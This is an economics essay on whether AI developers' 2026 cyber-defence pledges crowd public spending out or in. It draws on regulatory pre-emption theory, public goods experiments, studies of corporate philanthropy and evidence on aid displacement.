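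Governments have shown some signs of responding. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft from June, includes a section on supporting maintainers of critical open-source software. A letter on a U.S. House of Representatives website cites the alarm that Mythos caused among financial regulators and allied governments as a reason for federal action. In April the UK Government asked AI companies to help build national cyber defences and, in the same announcement, added £90 million of public money over three years.

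None of this shows that gifts brought in the public money. Mythos's capabilities frightened governments, which would have had reason to act even if Anthropic had given nothing away. A growing threat raises public and private spending together, which can make it look as if one attracted the other.

### Voluntary action that averts a rule

Governments can also require developers to pay for defence, or to make their models less dangerous. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why firms might act voluntarily to prevent such rules. In their model, the public must spend time and money to organise before it can win a regulation. Firms act first, and can do enough voluntarily that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

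Suppose a successful campaign would bring in a levy that raises total defence funding from the developers to 100, and each dollar of defence is worth $2 to the public. The campaign costs the public 30. If the developers give nothing, the public gains 200 from the levy, so it campaigns and nets 170. But if the developers have already given 86, the levy would add only 14 of defence, worth 28 to the public. That is less than the campaign costs, so the public doesn't campaign.

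Both sides are better off. The developers pay 86 instead of 100, and the public gets defence worth 172 without a campaign, instead of a net 170 after paying for one. Society gains 86 (172 minus the cost of the gift), compared with 70 under the levy, even though there is slightly less defence. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003), Lyon argued more generally that industry self-regulation is unlikely to harm the public, because activists who find it inadequate can still use the political resources they have saved.

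The size of the gift depends on the threat. If a campaign cost 150, the developers could prevent it by giving 26. If it cost more than 200, a developer that only wanted to avoid a levy would give nothing. Maxwell and his co-authors found a similar pattern in American data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms reduced their releases when that threat grew.

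The public can lose if the threat of a campaign fades after a gift has prevented one. Suppose anger over an AI-enabled attack makes a campaign cheap, so the developers give 86 and the campaign never starts. A year later the anger has passed and a new campaign would cost 150. The developers can then cut their gift to 26, which is worth 52 to the public, whereas a levy would have kept raising 100 a year, worth 200. Lyon's reassurance depends on the public being able to campaign later at roughly the same cost.

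It also depends on the public knowing what it has received. If credits with a list price of 86 produce only 40 of defence, people who take the list price as the value will not campaign, and will end up with 80 when they could have had 170. Developers also need to satisfy only those who would otherwise have campaigned. If banks and large hospitals would have led the campaign, protecting them may be enough to prevent a levy that would also have paid for the defence of small water utilities.

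Money can't replace some rules. A requirement to test a model before release can prevent harm, whereas credits help victims cope with it afterwards. If gifts averted such a requirement, they could increase funding for defence but also greatly increase the need for it.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is Lyon's main example of pre-emption. After a leak of toxic gas from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, a survey by the American trade association found that the public trusted chemical firms about as little as tobacco firms. The association then required firms to follow a set of safety and environmental codes as a condition of membership. A former president of the association called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate". The August letter on cyber defence was not binding, so by itself it hardly reduces what a levy could add.

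A single firm may instead want stricter rules. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, volunteered to stop making them by 1999 because the chemicals damaged the ozone layer. By June 1990 governments had agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont was ahead of its rivals in developing substitutes, so it gained most from the stricter rule. Its promise had also shown regulators that the change was affordable. A developer that already spends heavily on defence could gain in the same way if the law required its competitors to do the same. The public may also benefit, as it did from the end of CFCs. But Lyon warns that a regulator who mainly wants to help a domestic firm could use the same kind of evidence to justify a rule that harms consumers.

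Governments can also adopt voluntary programmes because a rule has failed. In 1993 the Clinton administration dropped its proposed energy tax because of political opposition and turned to subsidies and voluntary schemes. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, describes such agreements between governments and firms as potentially weak tools for times when taxes are politically impossible. So if AI developers make large gifts and there is no AI levy, that is poor evidence that the gifts prevented one. But Lyon also warns that firms have more reason to fight a tax if they expect a friendly voluntary programme to follow its defeat.

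The UK Government invited businesses to sign a voluntary cybersecurity pledge to make security a board-level responsibility, join a free warning service and require basic security certification from their suppliers. By contrast, since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Developers' gifts came too late to pre-empt the Act. TNW's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence* pointed out that it made compulsory much of what the August signatories were urging companies to do.

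### What developers asked of governments in 2026

Developers' requests in 2026 don't fit the simple view that they give to keep governments away. If that were their aim, one would expect them to ask for as little government as possible.

In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI asked the government to share threat intelligence faster and to lead a real-time hub through which AI companies and others could coordinate their responses to attacks. It asked for little money, but it planned to reach small hospitals and water utilities partly through programmes supported by CISA, the federal agency that helps protect American infrastructure. If the government cut those programmes because OpenAI was helping, OpenAI would lose one of its ways of delivering that help.

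By August, when it organised the open letter, OpenAI was asking governments for money as well.

Anthropic (2026) had published a longer list in its Advanced AI Framework in June. It wanted governments to fund the maintenance of open-source software, engineers and shared security centres for poor utilities, and enough staff and systems to handle 10 to 100 times the current volume of reported flaws. It also wanted faster detection of outbreaks and stockpiles of protective masks. Some of this would increase demand for Anthropic's models. But the list also includes spare hardware for electricity grids and devices that keep industrial equipment off the internet, and a company looking only for customers would have had little reason to add these.

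The framework suggests a common industry fund to pay the independent evaluators who would test developers' models, but it doesn't propose a levy on developers to pay for resilience measures. Taxpayers would thus pay most of the cost of resilience, unless governments chose to recover it from the industry.

Anthropic proposed that developers with large models and large AI revenues or research budgets should have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and submit to outside evaluation. It also set out ways for an agency to fine them or stop them from releasing further models. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government able to "block or deter" dangerous releases, but without overly broad powers.

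OpenAI also asked for binding rules. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, it argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development. It proposed that CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, carry out a compulsory evaluation before release. But Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. OpenAI also wanted the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that this could remove working state rules years before CAISI has the methods to replace them. Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless Congress first passed a federal regime at least as strong as its own proposals.

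These documents are evidence against the idea that the leading developers give to avoid all regulation, but they don't rule out subtler motives. OpenAI's blueprint could leave it with weaker rules for some years, and Anthropic's could raise rivals' costs, as DuPont's promise did. A public request is also cheap compared with what a company may later spend on lobbying over the details.

### What each view predicts for public budgets

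Suppose a state spent $20 million on cyber defence last year and, because the threat is growing, would have spent $26 million this year without a gift. A developer then gives it credits really worth $4 million. In the last row of the table, the state spends an extra $1 million on staff to repair the problems it finds using the credits.

| How the state responds | State's own spending ($ million) | Total defence ($ million) |
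|---|---|---|
| Cares only about the total | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| Treats the gift as income and spends 5% of it on defence | 22.2 | 26.2 |
| Keeps to its planned budget | 26.0 | 30.0 |
| Hires staff to repair what the credits find | 27.0 | 31.0 |

The state's budget rises in every row, even when the gift displaces public money dollar for dollar, so a rising budget doesn't rule out full displacement. A falling budget doesn't prove displacement, because the cuts may have other causes. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the Trump administration had already slashed CISA's funding and staff and had proposed further cuts. OpenAI made its $1 billion pledge five months later, so the pledge can't have caused those decisions.

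The two views differ more clearly on which parts of a budget would change. If gifts displace public money, governments would first cut spending on what developers now supply, such as scanning tools and model access, and places that received large gifts would cut more than similar places that received little. If gifts attract public money, the places with large gifts would spend more on engineers and maintainers, especially where a matching scheme rewards them for it. Both could happen at once if a state cancelled a software contract and used the savings to hire people.

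Gifts might pre-empt a levy or stricter rules without visibly changing spending. If they do, proposals for these measures will stall after large pledges, and developers will give more when such a proposal looks likely to pass and less once it has failed.

The timing of OpenAI's pledge makes displacement a particular risk for American states. Most begin their budget year in July, but Daybreak's support ends in March unless OpenAI renews it. If one of these states cut its next budget because of Daybreak, the support could end four months before the cut took effect.

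## What experiments and corporate records show about motives

Economists have to infer donors' motives from their behaviour. For decades they have run experiments, mostly with students, in which a selfish person would give nothing, and measured how much people gave. For companies, they have to rely on tax filings and sales figures, and look for gifts that correlate with the company's interests.

### One round of the standard experiment

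*Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research* (Ledyard, 1995) describes a simple public goods experiment. Four students each receive $5. Without talking, each puts as much of it as they like in an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four, regardless of what each gave. Each dollar given therefore returns 50 cents to the giver and provides $1.50 in total to the other three. The gifts in this table are invented.

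| Student | Gives | Keeps | Receives from the fund | Takes home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $5 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| Ben | $3 | $2 | $5 | $7 |
| Carla | $2 | $3 | $5 | $8 |
| Dan | $0 | $5 | $5 | $10 |

Dan does best by giving nothing. If he had also given his $5, the fund would have paid everyone $7.50, and he would have gone home with that instead of $10. Each student does better by giving nothing, whatever the others do, so four selfish students would give nothing and leave with $5 each, even though they would leave with $10 each if all four gave everything.

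Real groups usually give $8 to $12 of their $20, or 40% to 60%. Strict self-interest predicts $0 and full cooperation predicts $20, and Ledyard concludes that neither theory is right.

### How giving changes with repetition

People who play repeatedly tend to give less over time. In a 1984 experiment described by Ledyard, Isaac, Walker and Thomas had groups of four or ten students play ten rounds. On average the students gave 51% of their money in the first round and 37% in the last. Most of the fall came from groups in which each dollar given returned only 30 cents to the giver, where giving fell from 43% to 17%. Where it returned 75 cents, giving fell only from 60% to 57%. In another experiment, with much lower returns, giving fell from 68% to 8%.

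Students in these experiments may give less in later rounds because they gradually work out that giving loses them money, or because they give early to encourage the others and stop as the end approaches. In 1988 Andreoni tried to find out which by keeping some groups of five together for all ten rounds and reshuffling others after every round. Only players who stay together have a reason to encourage each other, so they should have given more if that was their motive. They gave less, about 17 of their 50 tokens a round compared with 21 in the reshuffled groups. But Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, combined 27 studies covering 711 groups and found that groups that stayed together gave more, so the question is still open.

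Another explanation is that many people give only if others do. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social preferences, beliefs and the dynamics of free riding*, measured how each participant's gift depended on the gifts of the rest. They classed 55% as conditional cooperators, who give if others give, and 23% as free-riders, who never give. Another 12% gave more as others gave more, up to a point, and then gave less.

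A mixture like this can make contributions fall even if nobody learns anything about the game. Suppose three members of a group of four each give the group's average from the previous round, and the fourth gives nothing. If the three start at $4 each, the average is $3. They each give $3 next, which lowers the average to $2.25, and by the fifth round it is below $1.

This reverses the standard model's prediction, because a conditional cooperator gives more when it sees a rival give more. The order of Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges fits this pattern better, though the growing threat could explain it too. But if developers behave like most of these students, a rich company that gives nothing makes the others less willing to keep giving.

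### Group size and the giver's own return

Olson's argument that large groups serve their common interests badly combines two effects. A large group has more members, and each member usually gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own gift. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, varied the two separately. Larger groups did worse when the individual return fell as the group grew. When it stayed the same, Isaac and Walker found no harmful effect of numbers alone. The 1984 experiment had pointed the same way:

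| Return to the giver from each dollar | Groups of four gave | Groups of ten gave |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 19% | 33% |
| 75 cents | 57% | 59% |

In *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) tested groups of up to 100, and their results contradicted the view that larger groups must fall further short of the best joint outcome. With a return of 30 cents, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to that outcome than groups of four and ten. To save money, they gave most of these students extra course credit instead of cash.

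Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues later ran a test with cash, reported in *Public good provision by large groups* (2019). They linked four German laboratories over the internet so that up to 100 people could play at once, and set the return as low as 2 or 4 cents per euro. Contributions followed much the same pattern as in groups of eight with a return of 25 cents, where members gave about 40% of their money at the start and about 13% by the end. On Olson's account, hardly anyone in the large groups should have given.

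Halving each member's return per euro given, from 4 cents to 2 cents, reduced gifts sharply. Weimann and colleagues think people respond to how obvious the joint gain is. In a group of 100 with a return of 4 cents, each euro given creates 4 euros for the group. In a group of 60 with a return of 2 cents, it creates only 1.20 euros, so the advantage of cooperating is easy to overlook.

This is encouraging for societal defence. In the standard model, a small share of the benefit is enough to deter a developer from giving, but these players gave despite tiny shares. However, the experimenters told every player exactly what a gift would return, and nobody can tell a developer exactly what a month of software repair will return. Everyone who benefited in the laboratory could also give, whereas most hospitals and water utilities cannot pay into a fund for everyone else. A developer that waits for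 other beneficiaries to contribute may therefore wait a long time.

Zelmer's results also suggest reasons to expect both more and less giving from developers. Giving was higher when players could communicate, and developers talk to one another and sign joint letters. In one early experiment that Ledyard includes, 31% of players cooperated without discussion and 71% with it. But giving was lower in groups with unequal wealth and among experienced players. AI developers differ greatly in wealth and have finance departments that can calculate what the company would gain or lose by giving.

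### How much of this is generosity

Students probably give some of the money in these experiments by mistake. Ledyard reports a version in which each dollar given returned $1.43 to the giver, so even a purely selfish player should have given everything. Players gave about 40% on average. Either many of them didn't realise that giving would earn them more, or some disliked helping the others more than they liked the money.

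In the ordinary public goods game, the selfish choice is to give nothing, so players can err only by giving too much, which looks like generosity. A fairer test needs a game in which a selfish player would give something, as each firm does in the five-firm example, because players can then also err by giving too little.

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, built such a game. Three players each had seven tokens and a table of the payoffs from every combination of gifts. If each player gave three tokens, each earned 61 cents, and none could earn more by changing only their own gift. If each gave six, each earned $1.09. But a player who gave nothing while the other two gave six each would earn $2.10.

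Over 20 rounds, players gave an average of 2.78 tokens, slightly below the three that self-interest predicts and less than half of the six that would have been best for the group. So the large excess giving seen in the standard experiment disappears when players can give either more or less than the theory predicts. The result supports the view that voluntary contributions fall short of what is best for the group, by roughly the amount the theory predicts.

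### What happens when a tax does part of the giving

Andreoni was mainly interested in whether taxes crowd out private donations. A second set of players faced the same payoffs, but two of each player's seven tokens went into the fund automatically, like a tax. Someone who cares only about the totals should then give two fewer tokens voluntarily, which would leave the fund unchanged.

Taxed players contributed an average of 3.35 tokens each, including the tax. The two-token tax raised the fund by only 0.57 tokens per player because players cut their voluntary gifts by 1.43. Crowding out was 71.5%, compared with the 100% expected if players cared only about the fund's total.

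Some of the gap might be mechanical, because a taxed player's total could not fall below two tokens, while about 16% of the untaxed players' choices were gifts of zero or one. But taxed players also chose totals of four or more in 39% of rounds, compared with 26% for untaxed players, which the two-token minimum can't explain. Andreoni ran two more versions to check whether the payoff table's layout had influenced people, and the results hardly changed.

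Andreoni regrouped the players every four rounds. In the last round of each grouping, crowding out rose to 84%, so players may have done some of the extra giving to encourage partners they would meet again.

The result is consistent with warm glow, but Andreoni mentions that players may instead have been less afraid of being exploited, because the tax guaranteed that everyone else would put in at least two tokens. An AI developer that gives for warm glow will give whether or not its rivals do, while one that mainly hates paying for free-riders might give more on top of a levy, since the levy would ensure that everyone paid something.

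Other experiments have produced different estimates of crowding out. *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous* (Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, 2004) reports almost complete crowding out under Andreoni's conditions. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) lists estimates of 74% and 90%, and an experiment in which crowding out was either zero or complete depending on how the experimenters described the tax.

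### Separating warm glow from concern for the result

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues argue that a single measurement of crowding out (how much donors cut their own gifts when others give) can't reveal people's motives, because the amount depends on how much others already give. Donors to a poorly funded cause think mainly about the result, since another dollar does a lot of good. As others give more, each extra dollar achieves less but the satisfaction of giving remains, so crowding out should shrink.

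To test this, the researchers needed a cause with no other donors. They worked with a branch of the American Red Cross that helps families after house fires. They matched each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had burned, and the student could pay for books for that child. A research foundation gave a fixed sum, and nobody else gave the child any books. Each student made six decisions with different sums of money, and the researchers carried out one at random. The students gave about $21 on average, roughly half of what they had.

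In one pair of decisions, the student had $46 and the foundation gave $4, or the student had $40 and the foundation gave $10. The combined sum was $50 in both cases, so a student who cared only about the child's books would want the same total to go to them and would give $6 less in the second case. The students gave about $5.80 less, which is 97% crowding out and statistically indistinguishable from 100%. In the other pair, the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34, the student's money again fell by $6, and the students gave about $4.90 less, or 82% crowding out.

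The researchers also raised the foundation's gift without taking anything from the student. That situation is closer to that of a developer whose rival donates.

| Foundation's gift | Cut in the student's gift per extra dollar, if the dollar comes out of the student's money | Cut if the dollar comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from $4 to $10 | 97 cents | 64 cents |
| Rises from $28 to $34 | 82 cents | 42 cents |

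The cuts are smaller in the last column because outside money leaves the student better off, and the student spends some of that gain on the child. As predicted, students offset less when the foundation was already giving more, though the evidence for this is firmer for outside money. If the true cut did not shrink, a difference as large as the one between 64 and 42 cents would appear by chance about 1% of the time, and one as large as that between 97 and 82 cents would appear 7% of the time.

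Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues then fitted the students' choices to the formula used in the warm-glow version of the five-firm example. They estimated a weight of 0.594 on the child's books and 0.021 on warm glow. The firms in the example had nearly the same weight on warm glow, 0.02, but a weight of only 0.1 on defence, so warm glow made up 17% of their reasons to give, compared with about 3% for the students. If developers' motives resemble the students', the 17% share is too optimistic.

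The students also varied widely around the average. The researchers classed 44% as caring only about the books, 39% as having both motives and 9% as giving only for warm glow. One student gave nothing in all six decisions, and five gave everything every time.

Even a weak taste for giving can matter in a large fund. According to the estimates, once others give a child more than about $62, a student with $40 has hardly any reason to add more except warm glow, and barely reacts to what others give. Offsetting should therefore be worst in neglected fields. If a new donor starts funding better protective masks, for example, the few funders who now give small amounts may cut back more than funders in a crowded field would.

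### Companies with political interests

The students in the Red Cross experiment gave anonymously unless they asked for an acknowledgement. Companies usually give in public, and may want something in return from their regulators.

Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, examined grants by the charitable foundations of large American companies. They matched each grant to the recipient charity's congressional district and identified the congressional committees that mattered to each company. When a district's representative joined one of those committees, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the district. When a representative left Congress, giving to the district fell for a while. Donations from the companies' political action committees, which fund election campaigns, followed the same pattern, as did foundation grants to charities with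 personal links to politicians.

Need does not easily explain these patterns, since a town doesn't become poorer when its representative changes committees. The researchers estimate that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is two and a half times what companies give through political action committees and about 35% of what they spend on federal lobbying.

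The estimate depends on a model of how companies seek influence, and the study doesn't establish what politicians did in return. The method detects only gifts that follow particular members of Congress. A company that gives to improve its standing with the public, or with government in general, has no reason to move its grants when committee seats change, so the other 94% may include broader political motives.

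In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues (2021) studied public comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Agencies must usually invite these comments before they make a rule. The researchers found that a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company soon after receiving a grant from that company's foundation. Its comments were also closer in wording to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comments.

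Companies may be funding groups that already agree with them rather than buying opinions, and a grant may only give such a group enough staff to write a comment. Either way, an official who doesn't know about the grant may treat the company's and the group's comments as independent.

These findings matter more for cash than for most credits. A water utility that scans its code with a free model has little reason to comment on AI policy, but an open-source foundation or a safety research group may well comment on proposed AI rules. The OpenAI Foundation planned grants in both cybersecurity and model safety. Political motives are probably also stronger among AI developers than in the average large company, because in 2026 governments were deciding how to regulate the developers' main product. The simplest safeguard is for a grantee to state in its policy comments who funds it.

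### Companies that want sales, and managers who want credit

Lev, Petrovits and Radhakrishnan (2010), in *Is Doing Good Good for You?*, asked whether giving raises revenue or whether growing companies just have more to give. In records of American public companies from 1989 to 2000, growth in giving predicted later growth in sales, while growth in sales predicted later giving weakly at best. The link between giving and later sales was strongest for companies that sell mainly to individual consumers, and companies that gave more also had more satisfied customers.

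Timing is useful evidence, but it doesn't prove that the gifts caused the sales. A company about to launch a popular product may give more because its managers already expect a good year. The finding also fits developers of popular consumer chatbots, which have a large audience for their good works, better than developers that sell to organisations. A hospital or bank choosing a model will look harder at price and performance. The study also didn't test whether gifts of a company's own product, such as credits, turn recipients into customers.

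If giving raises sales, that supports the case that firms' own motives will be enough to sustain the funding. But a study that compares generous companies with less generous ones can't show how much each would gain if every developer made a similar pledge.

Managers may also give company money away for their own satisfaction or prestige. Masulis and Reza (2015), in *Agency Problems of Corporate Philanthropy*, found that large American companies gave more when the chief executive had charitable connections, and less when the chief executive owned more of the company's shares or when governance was stronger. A 2003 cut in the tax on dividends made it more attractive to pay money out to shareholders, and companies that raised their dividends tended to reduce their giving. Investors also placed less value on the cash held by companies that gave more.

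Masulis and Reza conclude that corporate donations serve chief executives' interests and can reduce the value of the firm. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a founder with 2% of the shares bears only a small part of the cost of a corporate gift. But they measure harm by the loss to shareholders, and a gift that reduces shareholders' wealth can still be a net benefit to society.

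The practical weakness of such giving is that it depends on particular people. If a developer funds defence because its founders care about it, the funding may change when they leave or new shareholders gain influence.

### From students and large firms to a few developers

Laboratory estimates probably overstate how far developers would offset one another's gifts. Andreoni pointed out that laboratory experiments remove sympathy, peer pressure and attachment to particular causes, and that studies of actual donations had found crowding out of only 5% to 28%. But developers presumably care less about defence, relative to their own business, than the Pittsburgh students cared about a child who had just lost a home, which makes offsetting stronger in the standard model.

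The small number of AI developers is a more serious obstacle, because an average over hundreds of students or companies can be reliable and still be a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic will do. If developers were like a random draw from Fischbacher and Gächter's participants, a group of five would include at least one committed free-rider about 73% of the time. One board's decision could change total funding more than any of the effects in these studies.

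The corporate studies also rely on many years of records, while the large defence pledges date only from 2026. To apply the committee test to Daybreak, a researcher would need to know which utilities and local governments received access, when, and how much they used. The researcher could then check whether support went to the places with the weakest defences or to the districts of legislators who were writing AI laws.

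## Whether private gifts have lowered public budgets

AI developers' defence pledges are too recent to show up clearly in public budgets. Other fields have received private and foreign money alongside public money for decades, and economists have studied how each affects the other. Most of these studies measure donor crowding out, in which public grants reduce private gifts. Far fewer measure budget crowding out, the effect of gifts on public spending. Budget crowding out is the relevant effect here, because a state given free use of a model might cut its cyber budget. The two effects may differ in size because millions of donors make decisions differently from a single finance ministry.

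### When public grants reduce private gifts

A charity that wins a government grant may ask the public for less. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2010) used records of more than 8,000 charities to estimate crowding out at about 72%, so a $1,000 grant lowered private gifts by about $720. They attribute at least 70% of that fall, or $504, to reduced fundraising, which leaves at most $216 due to donors' own decisions. At the high end of their range, reduced fundraising explains more than the whole fall, and donors would have given slightly more than before if the charity had kept asking.

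Similarly, an agency head with free access to a model may stop asking the legislature for a scanning budget. The legislature would then spend less without having decided to rely on a company.

Other studies disagree about how large donor crowding out is, partly because the same events affect both public grants and private gifts. After a natural disaster, donors and the government both give more to the Red Cross, which can look as if public grants attract private gifts. Payne recognised this problem in an early study and estimated crowding out at about 50%, according to NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*. Andreoni, Payne and Smith, in *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?*, avoided much of the problem by comparing British charities that won lottery grants with charities that applied and failed. Overall, the winners did not lose other income,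 and small charities gained the most.

*Government support and charitable donations* (de Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined the earlier estimates and concluded that crowding out depends on context. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, a related review by de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, compared four theories of how public and private funding interact and found that none explained the varied results. The 72% figure is therefore one estimate among many, and it can't simply be reversed to predict how a government will respond to a developer's gift.

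### Gifts to American public colleges

Public colleges are a good place to test whether private gifts lower public budgets, because the same state legislature funds a college every year and can see how much its donors give. Becker and Lindsay (1994) studied this question in *Does the Government Free Ride?* Later work has extended the comparison between gifts and state funding over several decades.

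Sav (2012) used records of more than 1,000 American public colleges to estimate that each donated dollar displaced 83 cents of state funding. Sav compares this with 45 cents in the 1960s and $1.07 in the 1980s. The last figure, probably Becker and Lindsay's, means that colleges lost slightly more in state funding than they gained in donations.

Doctoral research universities lost less, at 71 cents, while two-year colleges and colleges whose highest degree is a master's lost about 87 cents. This may be because donors to research universities often restrict their gifts to work the state wouldn't have paid for, such as a new laboratory. A legislature can more easily offset a gift for general teaching.

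An earlier study by Sav, *Private giving crowding government funding in public higher education*, used a different statistical method and found displacement of only 43 cents per dollar donated. At that rate, a $10 million gift leaves a college $5.7 million better off, compared with $1.7 million at 83 cents.

The main difficulty is that colleges also respond to changes in state funding. A college that loses $5 million of state money will probably raise some of it back from alumni. Gifts then rise as public funding falls, as they would if the gifts had caused the cut. The earlier study used instrumental variables to deal with this. In this method, researchers find something that affects state funding only by changing gifts, and measure only the funding changes that follow from it. Such a variable is hard to find. A strong local economy, for example, makes alumni richer but also raises state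 tax revenue.

### Grants to American charities

Heutel's model predicted that private gifts could displace public spending dollar for dollar. Heutel also tested this on a large panel of charities' tax returns and, in the version published in 2014, found no evidence that private donations raised or lowered government grants. Heutel did find that government grants reassured private donors, and the effect was larger for younger charities, which donors know less about.

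This is the best evidence against the displacement view, but it covers only money that passes through charities. If a company paid a charity to train hospital staff in security and the county responded by cutting its own training budget, public spending would fall, but the charity's tax return would show no change in its government grants. The return also combines grants from every level of government, so an increase from one agency can hide a cut by another.

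Also, unlike a state legislature, a grant-making agency may have hundreds of applicants and little idea what each one's donors gave last year. Heutel's result is therefore a better guide to what would happen to public grants for an open-source foundation than to what a state would do with its own security budget.

### Health aid and national health budgets

The most disputed evidence comes from foreign aid. Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, studied 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. They separated health aid paid to governments from health aid paid to other bodies, mostly charities, and estimated an equation that can be simplified to

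S = β₁A + β₂N + other influences

where S is what a government spends on health from its own revenue, A is health aid paid to the government and N is health aid paid to other bodies. All three are shares of national income. The other influences include income per person, the size of government, debt relief and the spread of HIV. If β₁ is −0.46, an extra dollar of aid to the government goes with a 46-cent cut in its own health spending.

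Lu and colleagues estimated β₁ at −0.46 with data from the World Health Organization (WHO) and −0.43 with data from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Each year's budget starts from the last one, so a cut can persist and grow. When they corrected for this, the estimates became −1.14 and −1.01, which would mean that governments eventually withdrew at least as much as donors put in. Even if the effect was only −0.43, donors had to give about $1.75 to raise public health spending by $1.

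Over the same 12 years, the governments' own health spending roughly doubled, but it grew less than it would have without the displacement. Displacement would take the same form in a cyber budget that is rising with the threat.

When aid went to charities and other private bodies instead, governments spent between 58 cents and $1.72 more of their own money on health for each dollar of it. Lu and colleagues could not say why. A charity that opens a clinic may create work for public hospitals, much as free scans create work for engineers, but donors may also prefer to fund charities in countries where the government is already spending more.

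The weakest part of the study is its data. More than a third of the WHO figures for government health spending were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Where both organisations had data, the correlation between the two sets was only 0.65. The researchers could trace only $5.7 billion of the $19 billion in health aid paid out in 2006 to the countries they studied.

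Lu and colleagues also had to calculate each government's own spending by subtracting the aid from total public health spending. This can make aid appear to displace public money when it has not. Suppose a government spends 100 of its own money and receives 10 in aid, but its accounts leave out the aid and show a total of 100. A researcher who subtracts the 10 will conclude that the government spent only 90 and that the aid displaced public money dollar for dollar. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that some governments might report their spending this way.

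David Roodman of the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, doubted that the study had established what caused what. Aid might make governments spend less, or donors might send more aid to countries whose governments spend little. Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two by using figures from earlier years as instruments. That works only if the earlier figures are connected with this year's budget only through aid, which is a strong assumption. Roodman did not get the data and computer code until January 2012, and he set out his objections in a letter to *The Lancet* that September, according to the center's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012).

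In May 2012 Batniji and Bendavid published another critique of the study, an essay arguing that a few unusual countries had produced the result. They withdrew the essay within weeks because they had reported the wrong regression. The correct one gave an effect about as large as the original (Batniji and Bendavid, 2012, *Retraction*).

Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, accepted that aid displaces governments' own health spending but stressed how much the effect varies. Some countries cut their health spending as aid rose, while others raised it. A separate study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand suggested that their governments spent more of their own money on HIV when donors spent more. Batniji and Bendavid think governments may be less likely to cut their own spending when aid extends a programme than when it pays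 for something they were already funding.

They also thought economists should have been surprised by how much health aid stays in health, rather than by how much is displaced. A government that treats the aid as extra income should spread it over everything it pays for, yet as much as half stays in health. They noted that state and local governments in the United States displaced between 10 and 75 cents of each dollar they received in grants from a higher level of government.

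*Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026) also estimates how governments' own health spending responds to health aid, using data from 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. Its measure of aid includes grants from the Gates Foundation, so some of it is private giving. A 1% increase in health aid through the public sector was associated with a 0.026% fall in the government's own health spending the next year. In the average country in the data, government health spending was about six times as large as this aid, so each extra dollar of aid was associated with a fall of roughly 16 cents. If the effect carries over from year to year, as the paper's equation implies, the fall eventually reaches about 52 cents.

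This estimate is well below the earlier ones, and the effect disappeared when Federspiel and Borghi measured spending per person instead of as a share of national income. They found no displacement of public spending by aid that went through charities and private bodies, but they also didn't find the increase that Lu and colleagues had reported.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Who receives the money | Change in public spending for each extra dollar |
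|---|---|
| American public colleges | 43 to 83 cents less in recent studies |
| American charities | No effect found |
| Governments of poorer countries, 1995–2006 | 43 cents to $1.14 less |
| Governments of poorer countries, 2005–2019 | About 16 cents less at first |
| Charities and private bodies in poorer countries, 1995–2006 | 58 cents to $1.72 more |
| Charities and private bodies in poorer countries, 2005–2019 | No effect found |

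Displacement appears when the money goes to the government or an institution it funds every year, but not when it goes to an independent charity. Federspiel and Borghi argue that this is because a government can adjust its budget only for money it can see and predict. A finance minister knows what donors have promised the health ministry, but may know nothing about a clinic run by a foreign charity.

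This explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that some governments are more responsible than others. It can't explain everything, because Sav's two estimates differ by 40 cents even though both are for colleges. Some of the disagreement comes from statistical method, and nobody has run an experiment in which governments receive gifts at random.

If developers' gifts work the same way, the risk of displacement is greatest when a developer gives credits to a state's technology department, which already has a budget for scanning software. It is smallest when a developer pays the volunteers who maintain a free software library, since most governments spend little on them and wouldn't notice the gift. OpenAI's six-month pledge may also displace less public money than a permanent one would, because a short offer is harder to build into a budget.

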